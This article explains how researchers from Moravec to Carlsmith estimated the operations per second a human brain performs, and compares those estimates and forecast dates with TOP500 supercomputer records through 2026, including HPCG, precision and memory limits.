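# When the fastest supercomputers matched estimates of human brain computation

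## How a brain is converted into operations per second

Since the 1980s a handful of researchers have tried to estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to match a human brain, and to predict when a machine that fast would exist. Their best-known estimates run from about 10^14 to 10^18, and the world's fastest supercomputers passed most of them between roughly 2005 and 2022. The main forecasters are Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University; Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author; and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Because no instrument can measure the brain's speed, they multiplied the number of neurons or synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) by the number of events per second in each and the number of operations per event. Changing what is counted can change the estimate a hundredfold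 or more.

### Units and benchmarks

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form similar to scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. A petaflop machine performs 10^15 per second and an exaflop machine 10^18. Moravec used an older unit, MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction may add two numbers, but it may also fetch one from memory or jump to another part of the program.

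Supercomputer speeds come mostly from the TOP500, a list published twice a year since 1993. It ranks machines by FLOP/s on a single benchmark, Linpack (or HPL), which times the solution of a large dense system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. In *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* (2015), the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers says he thinks Linpack is a poor guide to performance on the programs scientists actually run. He prefers a companion benchmark, HPCG, which requires more communication between processors and gives much lower scores.

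Instructions per second can't be converted to FLOP/s at a fixed rate. Early computers needed one or more instructions for each arithmetic operation, while later ones finish several operations in one clock cycle. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) compared machines rated in both FLOP/s and millions of instructions per second (MIPS). It found that FLOP/s rose a little more slowly than MIPS, roughly as MIPS to the power 0.89, and that the constant linking the two varied by at least a factor of a hundred between machines.

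The conversion also depends on how many bits each number uses. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives 5.9×10^10 64-bit operations per joule of electricity for the supercomputer El Capitan and about 4×10^13 4-bit operations per joule for an Nvidia B200 chip. Part of that gap comes from comparing a benchmark result with a manufacturer's peak figure, but much of it arises because operations on shorter numbers use less energy. Nobody knows how many bits a simulated synapse needs. Kurzweil's "calculations per second" (cps) is even less precisely defined, because one calculation can mean one synapse passing on one signal. Comparing any of these numbers with a Linpack score therefore requires a conversion that nobody has established to better than a factor of ten.

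### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from a piece of neural tissue whose job he thought engineers could already imitate. The retina, at the back of the eye, has about 100 million neurons and reports to the rest of the brain along a million nerve fibres. Moravec took each fibre to carry one detection, of an edge or of motion, for its own patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed around 100 instructions for one such detection. That gives:

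1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is by his reckoning about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying again gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, which is 10^14 instructions per second. (Sandberg and Bostrom's fitted relation would turn this into something nearer 3×10^13 FLOP/s, though the scatter in their data is wider than the correction.)

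Moravec's estimate depends heavily on how he scaled from the retina to the whole brain. He scaled by volume, but he also gave neuron counts of 10^8 for the retina and 10^11 for the brain, a ratio of 1,000. Scaling by neurons instead gives 10^12 operations per second, a hundred times lower, because on his figures the retina packs its neurons a hundred times more densely than the brain as a whole. His calculation gives no reason to think that volume tracks computation better than neuron count does. Sandberg and Bostrom list a similar retina calculation from 1989 by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who got 10^12 to 10^14. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, who studied the question for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found that mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use give ratios from 10^3 to 10^6, which spreads Moravec's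 result over 10^12 to 10^15.

The starting figure of 1,000 MIPS is doubtful as well, because the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and signals when something expected fails to appear. Researchers have since trained deep neural networks to predict the firing of the retina's output cells, and from these Carlsmith derives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, which scales up to 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. He gives these estimates little weight, since the networks may use far more arithmetic than the task requires and he had to guess how they would scale to a million cells.

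Moravec checked his brain estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to a task as unnatural as chess. That is plausible, but nobody had measured the fraction, and one three-hundredth would have sounded about as reasonable, so the check does little to narrow the range.

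Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second, divided among 100 billion neurons, gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he called "probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron". His estimate is for very efficient programs that reproduce the function of assemblies of about a thousand neurons without simulating the individual cells.

### Counting synapses

Kurzweil skipped the analogy and counted connections. The calculation in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, as Sandberg and Bostrom report it, is:

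10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2×10^16 calculations per second.

Six years later, in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that a functional equivalent of all the brain's regions would require about 10^16 cps. He acknowledged that some estimates were a hundred times lower, which would be Moravec's 10^14. For uploading, which means copying a particular person's mind into a computer, Kurzweil's figure was about 10^19, a thousand times higher than his first. Whether a machine has passed "Kurzweil's estimate" therefore depends on which of his two figures is used.

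The figure of 200 is more doubtful than the other two factors. Kurzweil assumes that every connection handles 200 events a second, all the time. Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires only about 0.1 to 1 times a second. At that rate, Kurzweil's formula gives 10^13 to 10^14 synaptic events a second, at least 200 times fewer than he assumed.

Whether 200 is an overcount depends on how the simulation runs. Some programs update every synapse at every tick of a clock, including the synapses that are silent. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give 0.1 milliseconds as a typical tick, which means 10,000 updates a second for each synapse. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike (a neuron's electrical pulse) arrives, and they estimate that this could reduce the computation needed for a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude.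 The reduction is smaller when many neurons fire at once, and neuron models that change continuously can be hard to run this way.

At the other extreme, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which describes a brain-inspired computer design, assumes that every neuron fires as fast as the pause it needs after each spike allows, or 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. At 10^3 to 10^4 FLOP per firing, 86 billion neurons would perform 8.6×10^16 to 1.72×10^18 FLOP/s. The paper also derives a figure of 6.24×10^18 FLOP/s from an assumed 7.5 exabytes of storage. These figures are better read as upper limits for that design, since real neurons fire at least a thousand times less often on average.

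Others had used the same multiplication with different inputs. Sandberg and Bostrom's collection includes Malickas (1996), who assumed 100 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and 100 to 1,000 events a second, and got 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second.

### Choosing a level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's report, usually known as the Roadmap, grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It covers whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain and building software that reproduces its internal workings closely enough to behave as the original would. This is more demanding than building a machine as capable as a brain. The report ranks possible models by level of detail on an eleven-step scale, from high-level modules (level 1) to quantum interactions between molecules (level 11).

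For each level they multiplied the number of things to simulate by the FLOP each one needs per time step, and then by the number of time steps per second. The three levels that matter most for comparison with supercomputers are these:

| Level | What the model tracks | Entities | FLOP per entity | Steps per second | Total they print (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
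| 4 | Spikes of single neurons and the changing state of synapses | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |

The factors in the level 4 row multiply to 10^19, but Sandberg and Bostrom print a total of 10^18. It is hard to tell which number is wrong, though the count of 10^15 connections looks deliberate, because their storage estimate for the same level also uses it. By their rule of thumb, a factor of ten shifts a forecast by about five years, which is tolerable for their purposes. But 10^18 is also exactly one exaflop, so anyone who treats the first exaflop machine as the moment of crossing is relying on a figure that may be ten times too low. Level 5 is also ambiguous, because Sandberg and Bostrom list 10^3 FLOP "per ms" for each compartment. If that is literally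 per millisecond, the total should be 10^21.

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought a brain emulation would need a model at around levels 4 to 6. Level 6, which adds the chemistry inside each compartment, requires 10^25 FLOP/s. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, while two others thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9, which require 10^27 and 10^30 FLOP/s. The first Roadmap figure that supercomputers reached was the 10^15 FLOP/s for level 3, but most participants did not expect a model at that level to work as an emulation.

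The scale depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. It holds that below some level between atoms and the whole brain, the details stop mattering, just as the electric currents in a chip stop mattering once you know its logic. They write that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the hardware requirements as "radically uncertain" for the same reason. They considered a minimal model with simple spiking neurons and a moderately complex one with five compartments per neuron, and concluded that either would need a large cluster of graphics chips to emulate a human brain. Both models leave out the lasting changes at synapses, so neither emulation could form new memories.

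Dettmers argues that the missing detail justifies a much larger number. Dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives its inputs, can produce spikes of their own before anything reaches the cell body. Dettmers compares a single neuron to a convolutional network, a type of artificial neural network that recognises images by passing small filters over them. His total is 1.075×10^21 FLOP/s, which he calls a lower bound because it omits gene regulation, protein signalling, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and learning.

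The researcher Steven Byrnes took the number apart. Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near*, sets out the multiplication behind it:

8.6×10^10 neurons × 200 steps per second × (10,000 synapses × 5 recent steps) × (250 dendritic branches × 5 recent steps)

Written this way, the formula requires a separate operation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch and every combination of their last five states. Byrnes finds that implausible. Most synapses are far from most branches, and any distant influence could be passed on as a summary, so the number of operations should grow with synapses plus branches instead of synapses times branches. That change cuts the total by a factor of about 250. A program can also keep the past in a few variables, which cuts it by another factor of 25, and most synapses are silent at any given step, which cuts it by perhaps another factor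 of ten. Together, these reductions come to a factor of roughly 50,000.

Byrnes asks readers not to treat 10^21 divided by 50,000 as his estimate, since he was only arguing against the 10^21 figure. On the omitted biology, he replies that a mechanism can be hard to understand and still take little computation to replace. For example, neuroscientists have struggled for generations to understand the neural circuits that produce rhythms, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with a sine function. In December 2025 he added that he no longer stood by many details in the opening of his post but was more confident than ever in its core argument.

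Byrnes seems clearly right about the arithmetic, but that doesn't rule out 10^21 FLOP/s, because there is another way to reach it. Carlsmith mentions a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues that used a deep neural network to imitate a detailed model of one neuron, and notes that a similar amount of computation per neuron could also imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. It is an open question whether the network is an efficient substitute for the neuron or uses more computation than necessary.

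### What would be enough for the tasks

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, such as reviewing a scientific paper within a week, given the right software. The computer would not have to copy the brain. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and used four methods.

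Joseph Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the signals that cells send one another. He starts from 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses each second. He allows 1 FLOP for each in a simple model and up to 100 to leave room for complications, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Deciding when each of the 10^11 neurons fires, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, takes another 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He guesses that learning fits within this range too, though he calls it a significant source of uncertainty. He expects other signalling, through glial cells or chemicals that diffuse widely, to add little because it is mostly slower or less precise.

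Moravec's functional method starts with a part of the brain that a computer can already imitate and scales up the computation required to the whole brain. Besides the retina, Carlsmith applies it to the visual cortex, using the image-classifying network EfficientNet-B2 for comparison. The network uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten images a second that people can recognise. He then supposes that classification takes up 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and that human-level performance would need a hundred times more computation than the network uses. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He describes those two inputs as "very made-up", and other choices widen the range to between 10^13 and 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

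The limit method uses physics to estimate the most computation the brain could perform. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. An ideal machine running on the brain's 20 watts could do about 7×10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased a single bit, or about 10^19 with current designs for multiplying circuits. This limit is not strict, because the brain may not use anything resembling FLOPs, but most of the experts Joe Carlsmith asked thought the true requirement was well below it.

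The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Carlsmith reports this method but did not check it. The research group AI Impacts used it to estimate 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s, while a loose comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests 10^14 or less.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform the brain's tasks, and that there is a less than 10% chance they require more than 10^21. These odds are his own judgment. He notes that he is a philosopher by training and warns that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. He also refuses to call 10^15 the brain's "equivalent". He compares this to a steel bridge, where one can ask how many bricks would be enough to build another bridge across the same river, but asking how many bricks the steel bridge is equal to has no clear meaning. It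 is also easier to show that a given number of FLOP/s is enough than to show that any smaller number would fail, so the true minimum could be lower than all of these figures.

Most of the newest figures come from the same few older calculations, so their clustering around 10^16 FLOP/s is weak evidence for that value. For the hardest tasks that people do, *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, raises Carlsmith's 10^15 by one to two orders of magnitude on the grounds that the brain is unusually efficient. This gives 10^24 FLOP per year, or about 3×10^16 FLOP/s, with a hundredfold uncertainty in each direction. Sharma adopts 10^16 as the middle of a published range of 10^15 to 10^17, partly based on the Roadmap, and says the question has "no canonical answer". Counting only spikes that cross synapses gives the low end of the range, and adding computation in dendrites and slower chemistry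 raises the estimate.

| Author and year | Method | Operations per second | What "match" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Robot-vision cost of the retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 instructions (10^12 if scaled by neurons) | Efficient programs that behave as a human does |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Neurons × connections × 200 per second | 2×10^16 calculations | The brain's raw processing capacity |
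| Kurzweil, 2005 | Functional equivalence of regions; finer simulation for uploading | 10^16 cps; about 10^19 cps | The same functions; a copy of one person |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Entities × FLOP × time steps | Level 3: 10^15; level 4: 10^18 (10^19 from the factors); level 5: 10^22 | An emulation of a brain at the chosen level of detail |
| Dettmers, 2015 | Each neuron as a convolutional network | 1.075×10^21, as a lower bound | The signal processing inside neurons |
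| Carlsmith, 2020 | Four methods, mainly the cost of signalling between cells | 10^15 more likely than not enough; mechanistic range 10^13 to 10^17 | Any cognitive task the brain can do, by any software |
| *GATE*, 2025 | Carlsmith's figure, raised for the brain's efficiency | About 3×10^16 | Running the hardest tasks to automate |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, 2025 | Neurons at their maximum firing rate; storage | 8.6×10^16 to 1.72×10^18; 6.24×10^18 | The capacity of a brain-inspired computer model |
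| Sharma, 2026 | Middle of the published range | 10^16 (10^15 to 10^17) | A rough yardstick, with no claim about minds |

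## Forecast dates and the TOP500 record

To turn an estimate of the brain's speed into a date, a forecaster needs the speed of today's fastest machine and the rate at which such machines improve. That rate can be expressed as a tenfold time, the number of years a trend takes to grow by a factor of ten. If the best machine is a thousand times too slow and the tenfold time is four years, the wait is twelve years. The TOP500 list comes out every June and November, so anyone who accepts Linpack FLOP/s as a stand-in for the forecasters' various units can check the forecast dates to within about six months.

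### Moravec's rising threshold

In 1998 Moravec wrote that the very biggest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of his brain estimate of 10^14 instructions per second, and that their successors "a decade hence" would be more than powerful enough. His first claim holds up, since the leader at the time, Intel's ASCI Red, had a Linpack score of 1.068×10^12 FLOP/s in TOP500, a factor of 94 below 10^14. IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10^14 in the June 2005 list, three years ahead of Moravec's date, with a score of 1.368×10^14. IBM had doubled the machine's size in the previous six months.

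He could have come closer with his own numbers. Moravec thought computer performance was doubling every 12 months in the late 1990s, and at that rate a hundredfold gain takes a little under seven years, which points to about 2005. Between ASCI Red and BlueGene/L the top score in fact doubled every 13.7 months. (If his instructions convert to 3×10^13 FLOP/s, as the fitted relation in the Roadmap suggests, the crossing came earlier still. Japan's Earth Simulator, the leader from June 2002, has 3.586×10^13 on the November list from TOP500 (2002).)

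The 10^14 figure was Moravec's third estimate, and he reviewed the earlier ones in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got 10^12 operations per second. In 1974 he thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, by wiring together a million single-chip computers, but nobody started one. By the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer to reach 10^12 in about 20 years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. ASCI Red, funded by a US defence computing programme, passed 10^12 in 1997, roughly when he had expected.

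In the mid-1980s Moravec began basing his estimate on the retina. He scaled up by neuron count and got 10^13, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by about 2020 or 2030. (The neuron counts in his 1998 paper would give 10^12, so he must have used different ones.) He then scaled by volume, which raised the estimate to 10^14. In his 1998 paper he predicted cheap machines of that power in the 2020s, and in 2004 he gave the date as about 2030, for a computer costing $1,000.

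The threshold rose a hundredfold, but the date for a cheap machine hardly changed because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected. The supercomputer date also changed little, because leading machines went from his lowest estimate, 10^12, to his highest, 10^14, in only eight years.

### Kurzweil's end of the decade

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that supercomputers were already at 10^14 calculations per second and would reach 10^16 around the end of the decade. He also expected 10^16 calculations per second to cost around $1,000 by 2020. Japan's K computer was the first machine to exceed 10^16 FLOP/s, with 1.051×10^16 in the November 2011 TOP500 list. It had led the June list at 8.16×10^15 FLOP/s, when it was half-built. If the end of the decade means 2010, Kurzweil's forecast was about a year too early.

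Kurzweil's forecast was easier than Moravec's because he was looking only five years ahead and was partly reporting builders' plans. He mentions two Japanese projects that were already aiming for 10^16 by the end of the decade. Such plans tend to slip by about a year.

Sandberg and Bostrom's collection of estimates lists Kurzweil's 1999 figure of 2×10^16 without a forecast date. China's Tianhe-2 was the first machine to exceed it, with 3.386×10^16 in the June 2013 TOP500 list. The previous leader, Titan, had fallen just short at 1.759×10^16. No machine has reached Kurzweil's figure for uploading a particular person, 10^19, on Linpack.

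### The Roadmap's extrapolation

Sandberg and Bostrom gave two dates for each level of brain model, both under the heading "$1 million". The later date assumes commodity computers, and the earlier one assumes supercomputers. For level 4, the spiking neural network, the dates are 2042 and 2019.

The supercomputer dates are easy to reproduce. Roadrunner, an IBM machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory, scored 1.026×10^15 FLOP/s in TOP500's *June 2008* list, and Sandberg and Bostrom found a tenfold time of 3.7 years in the TOP500 data for 1993 to 2008. For 10^18 FLOP/s that gives:

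log10(10^18 ÷ 1.026×10^15) × 3.7 = 2.99 × 3.7 ≈ 11 years, or 2019.

The same sum gives 2033 for level 5 and 2044 for level 6, dropping the fractions, and these are the years they print. (A footnote credits Roadrunner with 1.7 petaflops. That matches neither its Linpack score nor its theoretical peak of 1.376, and the Los Alamos fact sheet *Roadrunner* (2008) also has 1.026. The slip would move the dates by less than a year.)

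Roadrunner cost about $100 million, according to both the Roadmap and *No Surprise*, a news report on the June 2008 list (Ferguson 2008). A calculation that starts from Roadrunner's full speed therefore projects the speed of the world's fastest machines, at a hundred times the $1 million price in the heading. Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formula for how much supercomputer speed a dollar buys. It starts at 10.26 million FLOP/s in 2008 and uses the same tenfold increase every 3.7 years. By this formula, $1 million buys about 10^13 FLOP/s in 2008 and doesn't buy 10^18 until about 2026. The last column of the table below applies the formula to their thresholds, a calculation they don't make themselves.

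| Level | FLOP/s | Commodity computers, as printed | Supercomputers, as printed | Supercomputers at $1 million, from the price formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
| 4 | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5 | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6 | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

Their commodity dates do follow from the matching formula for commodity prices, with a budget of $1 million, so the error seems confined to the supercomputer column. It also makes their suggested adjustment for a $1 billion project wrong, which is to subtract 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates. Subtracting that from 2019 puts an exaflop machine in 2008, when $1 billion would have bought ten Roadrunners, or about 10^16 FLOP/s. The printed dates make sense only as forecasts for the fastest machine in the world, whatever it costs, and should be compared with the TOP500 on that basis.

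### The crossings

Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the first supercomputer to exceed 10^17 FLOPS, in the June 2018 TOP500 list. China's Sunway TaihuLight had reached 9.3×10^16 two years earlier, and its theoretical peak was already above 10^17. Frontier, also at Oak Ridge, passed 10^18 in the June 2022 list.

| Threshold (per second) | Whose estimate | Forecast for top machines | First No. 1 past it | Linpack score (FLOP/s) | Arrival against forecast |
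|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998 | 2008 | BlueGene/L, June 2005 | 1.368×10^14 | 3 years early |
| 10^15 | Roadmap level 3 | 2008 | Roadrunner, June 2008 | 1.026×10^15 | On time, but already built |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2005 | About 2010 | K computer, November 2011 | 1.051×10^16 | About 1 year late |
| 2×10^16 | Kurzweil, 1999 | None | Tianhe-2, June 2013 | 3.386×10^16 | |
| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | None | Summit, June 2018 | 1.223×10^17 | |
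| 10^18 | Roadmap level 4, as printed | 2019 | Frontier, June 2022 | 1.102×10^18 | 3 years late |
| 10^19 | Roadmap level 4, from its factors | 2022, on the same trend | None by November 2026 | | At least 4 years late |

An error of three years over a decade or so is small, but only two entries in the table really test forecasting. The Roadmap's 2008 date for level 3 was an observation, since Roadrunner was already running, and Kurzweil's date relied on announced projects. The other two are Moravec's decade, which was too late, and the Roadmap's 2019, which was too early.

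The 2022 date for 10^18 is also a little uncertain, because owners choose whether to submit their machines to the TOP500. insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) notes that China, by many accounts, already had two exascale systems running, one of them for more than a year. If those accounts are right, a supercomputer first reached 10^18 in 2021 or before, and the Roadmap was off by at most about two years.

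The last row matters more, because the printed total for level 4 may be ten times too low. The fastest listed machine in November 2026 is LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China, with 2.198×10^18 in the latest TOP500 list (TOP500, 2026). If the right requirement is 10^19, no listed machine has reached level 4, and the fastest would need to be about 4.5 times faster.

### Slower growth

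The time needed to gain that remaining factor depends on which part of the record one extrapolates from. The top score rose 1,074-fold from Roadrunner in 2008 to Frontier in 2022, or tenfold about every 4.6 years. It has only doubled since then, a rate of tenfold in about 15 years if measured to November 2026, or 13 if measured to June 2026, when LineShine first appeared. A single new machine could change this recent rate considerably. A listed machine would reach 10^19 in about three years at the earlier rate and in about ten at the recent one.

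The trend had already weakened before 2022. In late 2011 the K computer was slightly ahead of the Roadmap's line, which was then at 8.6×10^15 FLOP/s, but in 2018 Summit reached only about a quarter of the line's value. The line reaches nearly 10^20 FLOP/s by November 2026, some 44 times LineShine's score. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that full brain emulations should be possible before mid-century if level 5 models are detailed enough. The top machine would reach level 5's 10^22 FLOP/s in about 2043 at the 2008–2022 pace, but only around 2080 at the pace since, so their forecast now depends on growth picking up again.

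Electricity explains part of this. Roadrunner performed about 0.44 billion FLOP/s per watt and drew 2.3 megawatts. In 2022 Frontier performed 52.23 billion per watt, which implies that it drew about 21 megawatts. Most of the thousandfold gain in speed between them therefore came from efficiency, which improved about 120-fold, while power use grew ninefold. LineShine, in TOP500's *June 2026* list, is about twice as fast as Frontier was but draws 42.2 megawatts, about twice the power. That works out at 52.07 billion FLOP/s per watt, no better than Frontier four years earlier.

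LineShine may not represent the best chips available, since it uses Chinese-designed general-purpose processors and no accelerators (chips specialised for bulk arithmetic). But El Capitan, the American machine it displaced, performs only 60.94 billion operations per second per watt, 17% more than Frontier did in 2022. Sandberg and Bostrom had warned that adding more processors might soon run into limits on energy, cooling and space.

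Owners are also replacing their machines less often. In June 2005, faster systems pushed 201 of the previous 500 off the list. The November 2026 list has 27 new systems, which TOP500 describes as the lowest number ever by a wide margin, and the top ten did not change. The November 2025 list had 45 new systems, with a combined peak of 1.48 exaflops. The Next Platform (2025) calculated that the June 2025 list had added roughly twice as much capacity, and the November 2024 list nearly three times as much.

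Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, attributes the low turnover to AI data centres getting new hardware ahead of traditional supercomputers. That is plausible, but the TOP500 can't confirm it because the list doesn't include the chips that went elsewhere. Stalled efficiency would also lower turnover, since an owner gains less by replacing a machine when the new one needs nearly as much electricity for the same work. The two causes probably reinforce each other, because if chip designers focus on the arithmetic that AI companies want, the 64-bit arithmetic that Linpack measures will improve more slowly.

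### Unlisted machines and shorter numbers

The slowdown was therefore measured only in listed machines, and much of the world's computing is not on the list. The Next Platform cautions that the TOP500 far from covers the whole high-performance computing market. Microsoft's Eagle, seventh in November 2026, is the only machine in the top ten owned by a cloud company, and most large AI clusters don't appear. Chinese institutions have largely not taken part since 2023, when, according to TechSpot (2026), Beijing stopped submitting its most capable systems as relations with the United States worsened. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 18 Chinese systems and 163 American ones, a gap that partly reflects who submits. Experts quoted in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) thought LineShine's first place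 was stronger evidence of China's wish for self-sufficiency than of its position in AI.

The speed an AI company advertises for a cluster isn't directly comparable with LineShine's 2.198×10^18, because AI companies usually count 16-bit or 8-bit operations and Linpack requires 64-bit ones. A 16-bit number takes up a quarter of the space of a 64-bit number, so the same memory connection can deliver four times as many per second. Designers can also fit many more 16-bit multipliers on a chip, because the work of multiplying two numbers, and with it the size of the circuit, grows roughly with the square of the number of digits.

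The TOP500's companion benchmark for mixed precision lets a computer do most of its calculations in short number formats and then refine the answer to 64-bit accuracy. Frontier, which scored 1.102 exaflops on Linpack in June 2022, reached 6.86 on this test (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2022), or 6.2 times its Linpack score. LineShine's ratio is only 3.6, with 2.198 exaflops on Linpack and 7.92 on the mixed-precision test, because it has no accelerators built for short numbers. The ratio varies so much between these machines that there is no standard factor for converting an AI cluster's rating into a Linpack score.

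Advertised speeds are also usually theoretical peaks, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's maximum speed, whereas Linpack scores are measured in a timed run. Among the five fastest machines in TOP500's *June 2026* list, the Linpack score ranges from 51% of the theoretical peak for Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory, to 82% for Germany's JUPITER Booster. A cluster advertised at 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic could well score below LineShine on Linpack.

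64-bit speed may not be the right measure for a brain. If 16-bit precision is enough for a simulated synapse, the dates in the crossing table are too late for machines that are fast at low-precision arithmetic. LineShine ranks fourth on the mixed-precision test, so the leaders on that test may already have passed 10^19, a threshold no machine has reached in 64-bit arithmetic. A four- to sixfold increase in speed took about three years when speed grew tenfold every 4.6 years. At the pace since 2022, it would take about ten.

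## Whether a supercomputer could use its speed to run a brain

All of these dates come from Linpack scores, and Linpack is close to the easiest work for a supercomputer. It solves n equations with n unknowns, which takes about ⅔n³ operations on a table of only n² numbers, so the processor uses each number many times. It can load a block of the table into the small, fast memory on the chip and work on it for a long time before it needs the next block. *TOP500 at ISC’26* (Cozma, 2026) lists a theoretical peak of 2.735 exaflops for LineShine, whose Linpack score is 80% of that.

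A program that simulates spiking neurons can reuse much less of the data it reads from memory. When a neuron fires, the program looks up its several thousand synapses and adds a little to the input of each receiving neuron. It doesn't need those numbers again until the neuron next fires, perhaps a second or more later. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a formula that separates this delivery of spikes from the routine updating of neurons. If a neuron has 10,000 synapses and fires once a second, and the program updates it every 0.1 milliseconds, each simulated second requires 10,000 updates and 10,000 deliveries. The program can update neurons in the order they are stored in memory, but delivering spikes means accessing scattered locations and doing hardly any arithmetic at each. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that memory access, not arithmetic, limits the speed of these deliveries in *CerebroSim*,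 a program that runs a human-sized network on LineShine.

Many spikes must also travel between nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine. Messages in the LineShine run averaged 357 bytes, but network links typically need packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to approach full speed. Messages that small would use about 4.4% of a link's capacity if sent one at a time.

### Linpack against HPCG

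HPCG also solves linear equations, but ones in which nearly every coefficient is zero. The program sweeps through the few nonzero numbers again and again and does little with each before fetching the next. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) gives both scores for the largest machines:

| Machine | Linpack (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as a share of Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
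| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |

At 2.2×10^16 FLOP/s, LineShine still exceeds Moravec's 10^14, Carlsmith's 10^15, the Roadmap's 10^15 for level 3, Kurzweil's 10^16 and, narrowly, his earlier 2×10^16. It falls short of the 3×10^16 in *GATE* and is 45 times too slow for the 10^18 printed in the Roadmap for level 4. The oldest machine on the list above 10^16 is Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer from 2020, so by this measure supercomputers reached Kurzweil's 10^16 about nine years later than on Linpack. They reached his 2×10^16 in 2026 rather than 2013.

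HPCG is a fair guide to the performance that brain simulations achieve. The LineShine run sustained 24.44 petaflops on 81% of the machine's nodes, or 1.1% of the full Linpack score. Feng and colleagues estimate that a 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex on Fugaku reached 7.31 petaflops, or 1.7% of that machine's score. Better software can raise these shares. Feng and colleagues made their program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as a version using standard communication routines by bundling messages and sending them while the processors were busy with other work. This gain is useful but small compared with the hundredfold gap.

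### Room for the synapses

The Roadmap's level 4 needs 8,000 terabytes of memory to store 10^15 connections at eight bytes each. Four bytes record where the connection leads, and four hold its changing state. LineShine has 22,680 nodes with 576 gigabytes each, or about 13,100 terabytes. Frontier has about 10,100 terabytes, based on the node count and memory sizes in *Accelerating phase-field simulations on exascale computing systems for faster-than-real-time precipitate aging predictions* (2026). The same paper's figures give 2,800 for Summit, and Graph500, a ranking of machines by how fast they search networks, lists about 4,900 for Fugaku. Frontier was therefore the first TOP500 leader with enough memory for level 4, and also the first to reach 10^18 on Linpack.

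Level 5 needs 10,000 terabytes, which would fill Frontier almost completely. Level 6 needs a million, some 77 times what LineShine has.

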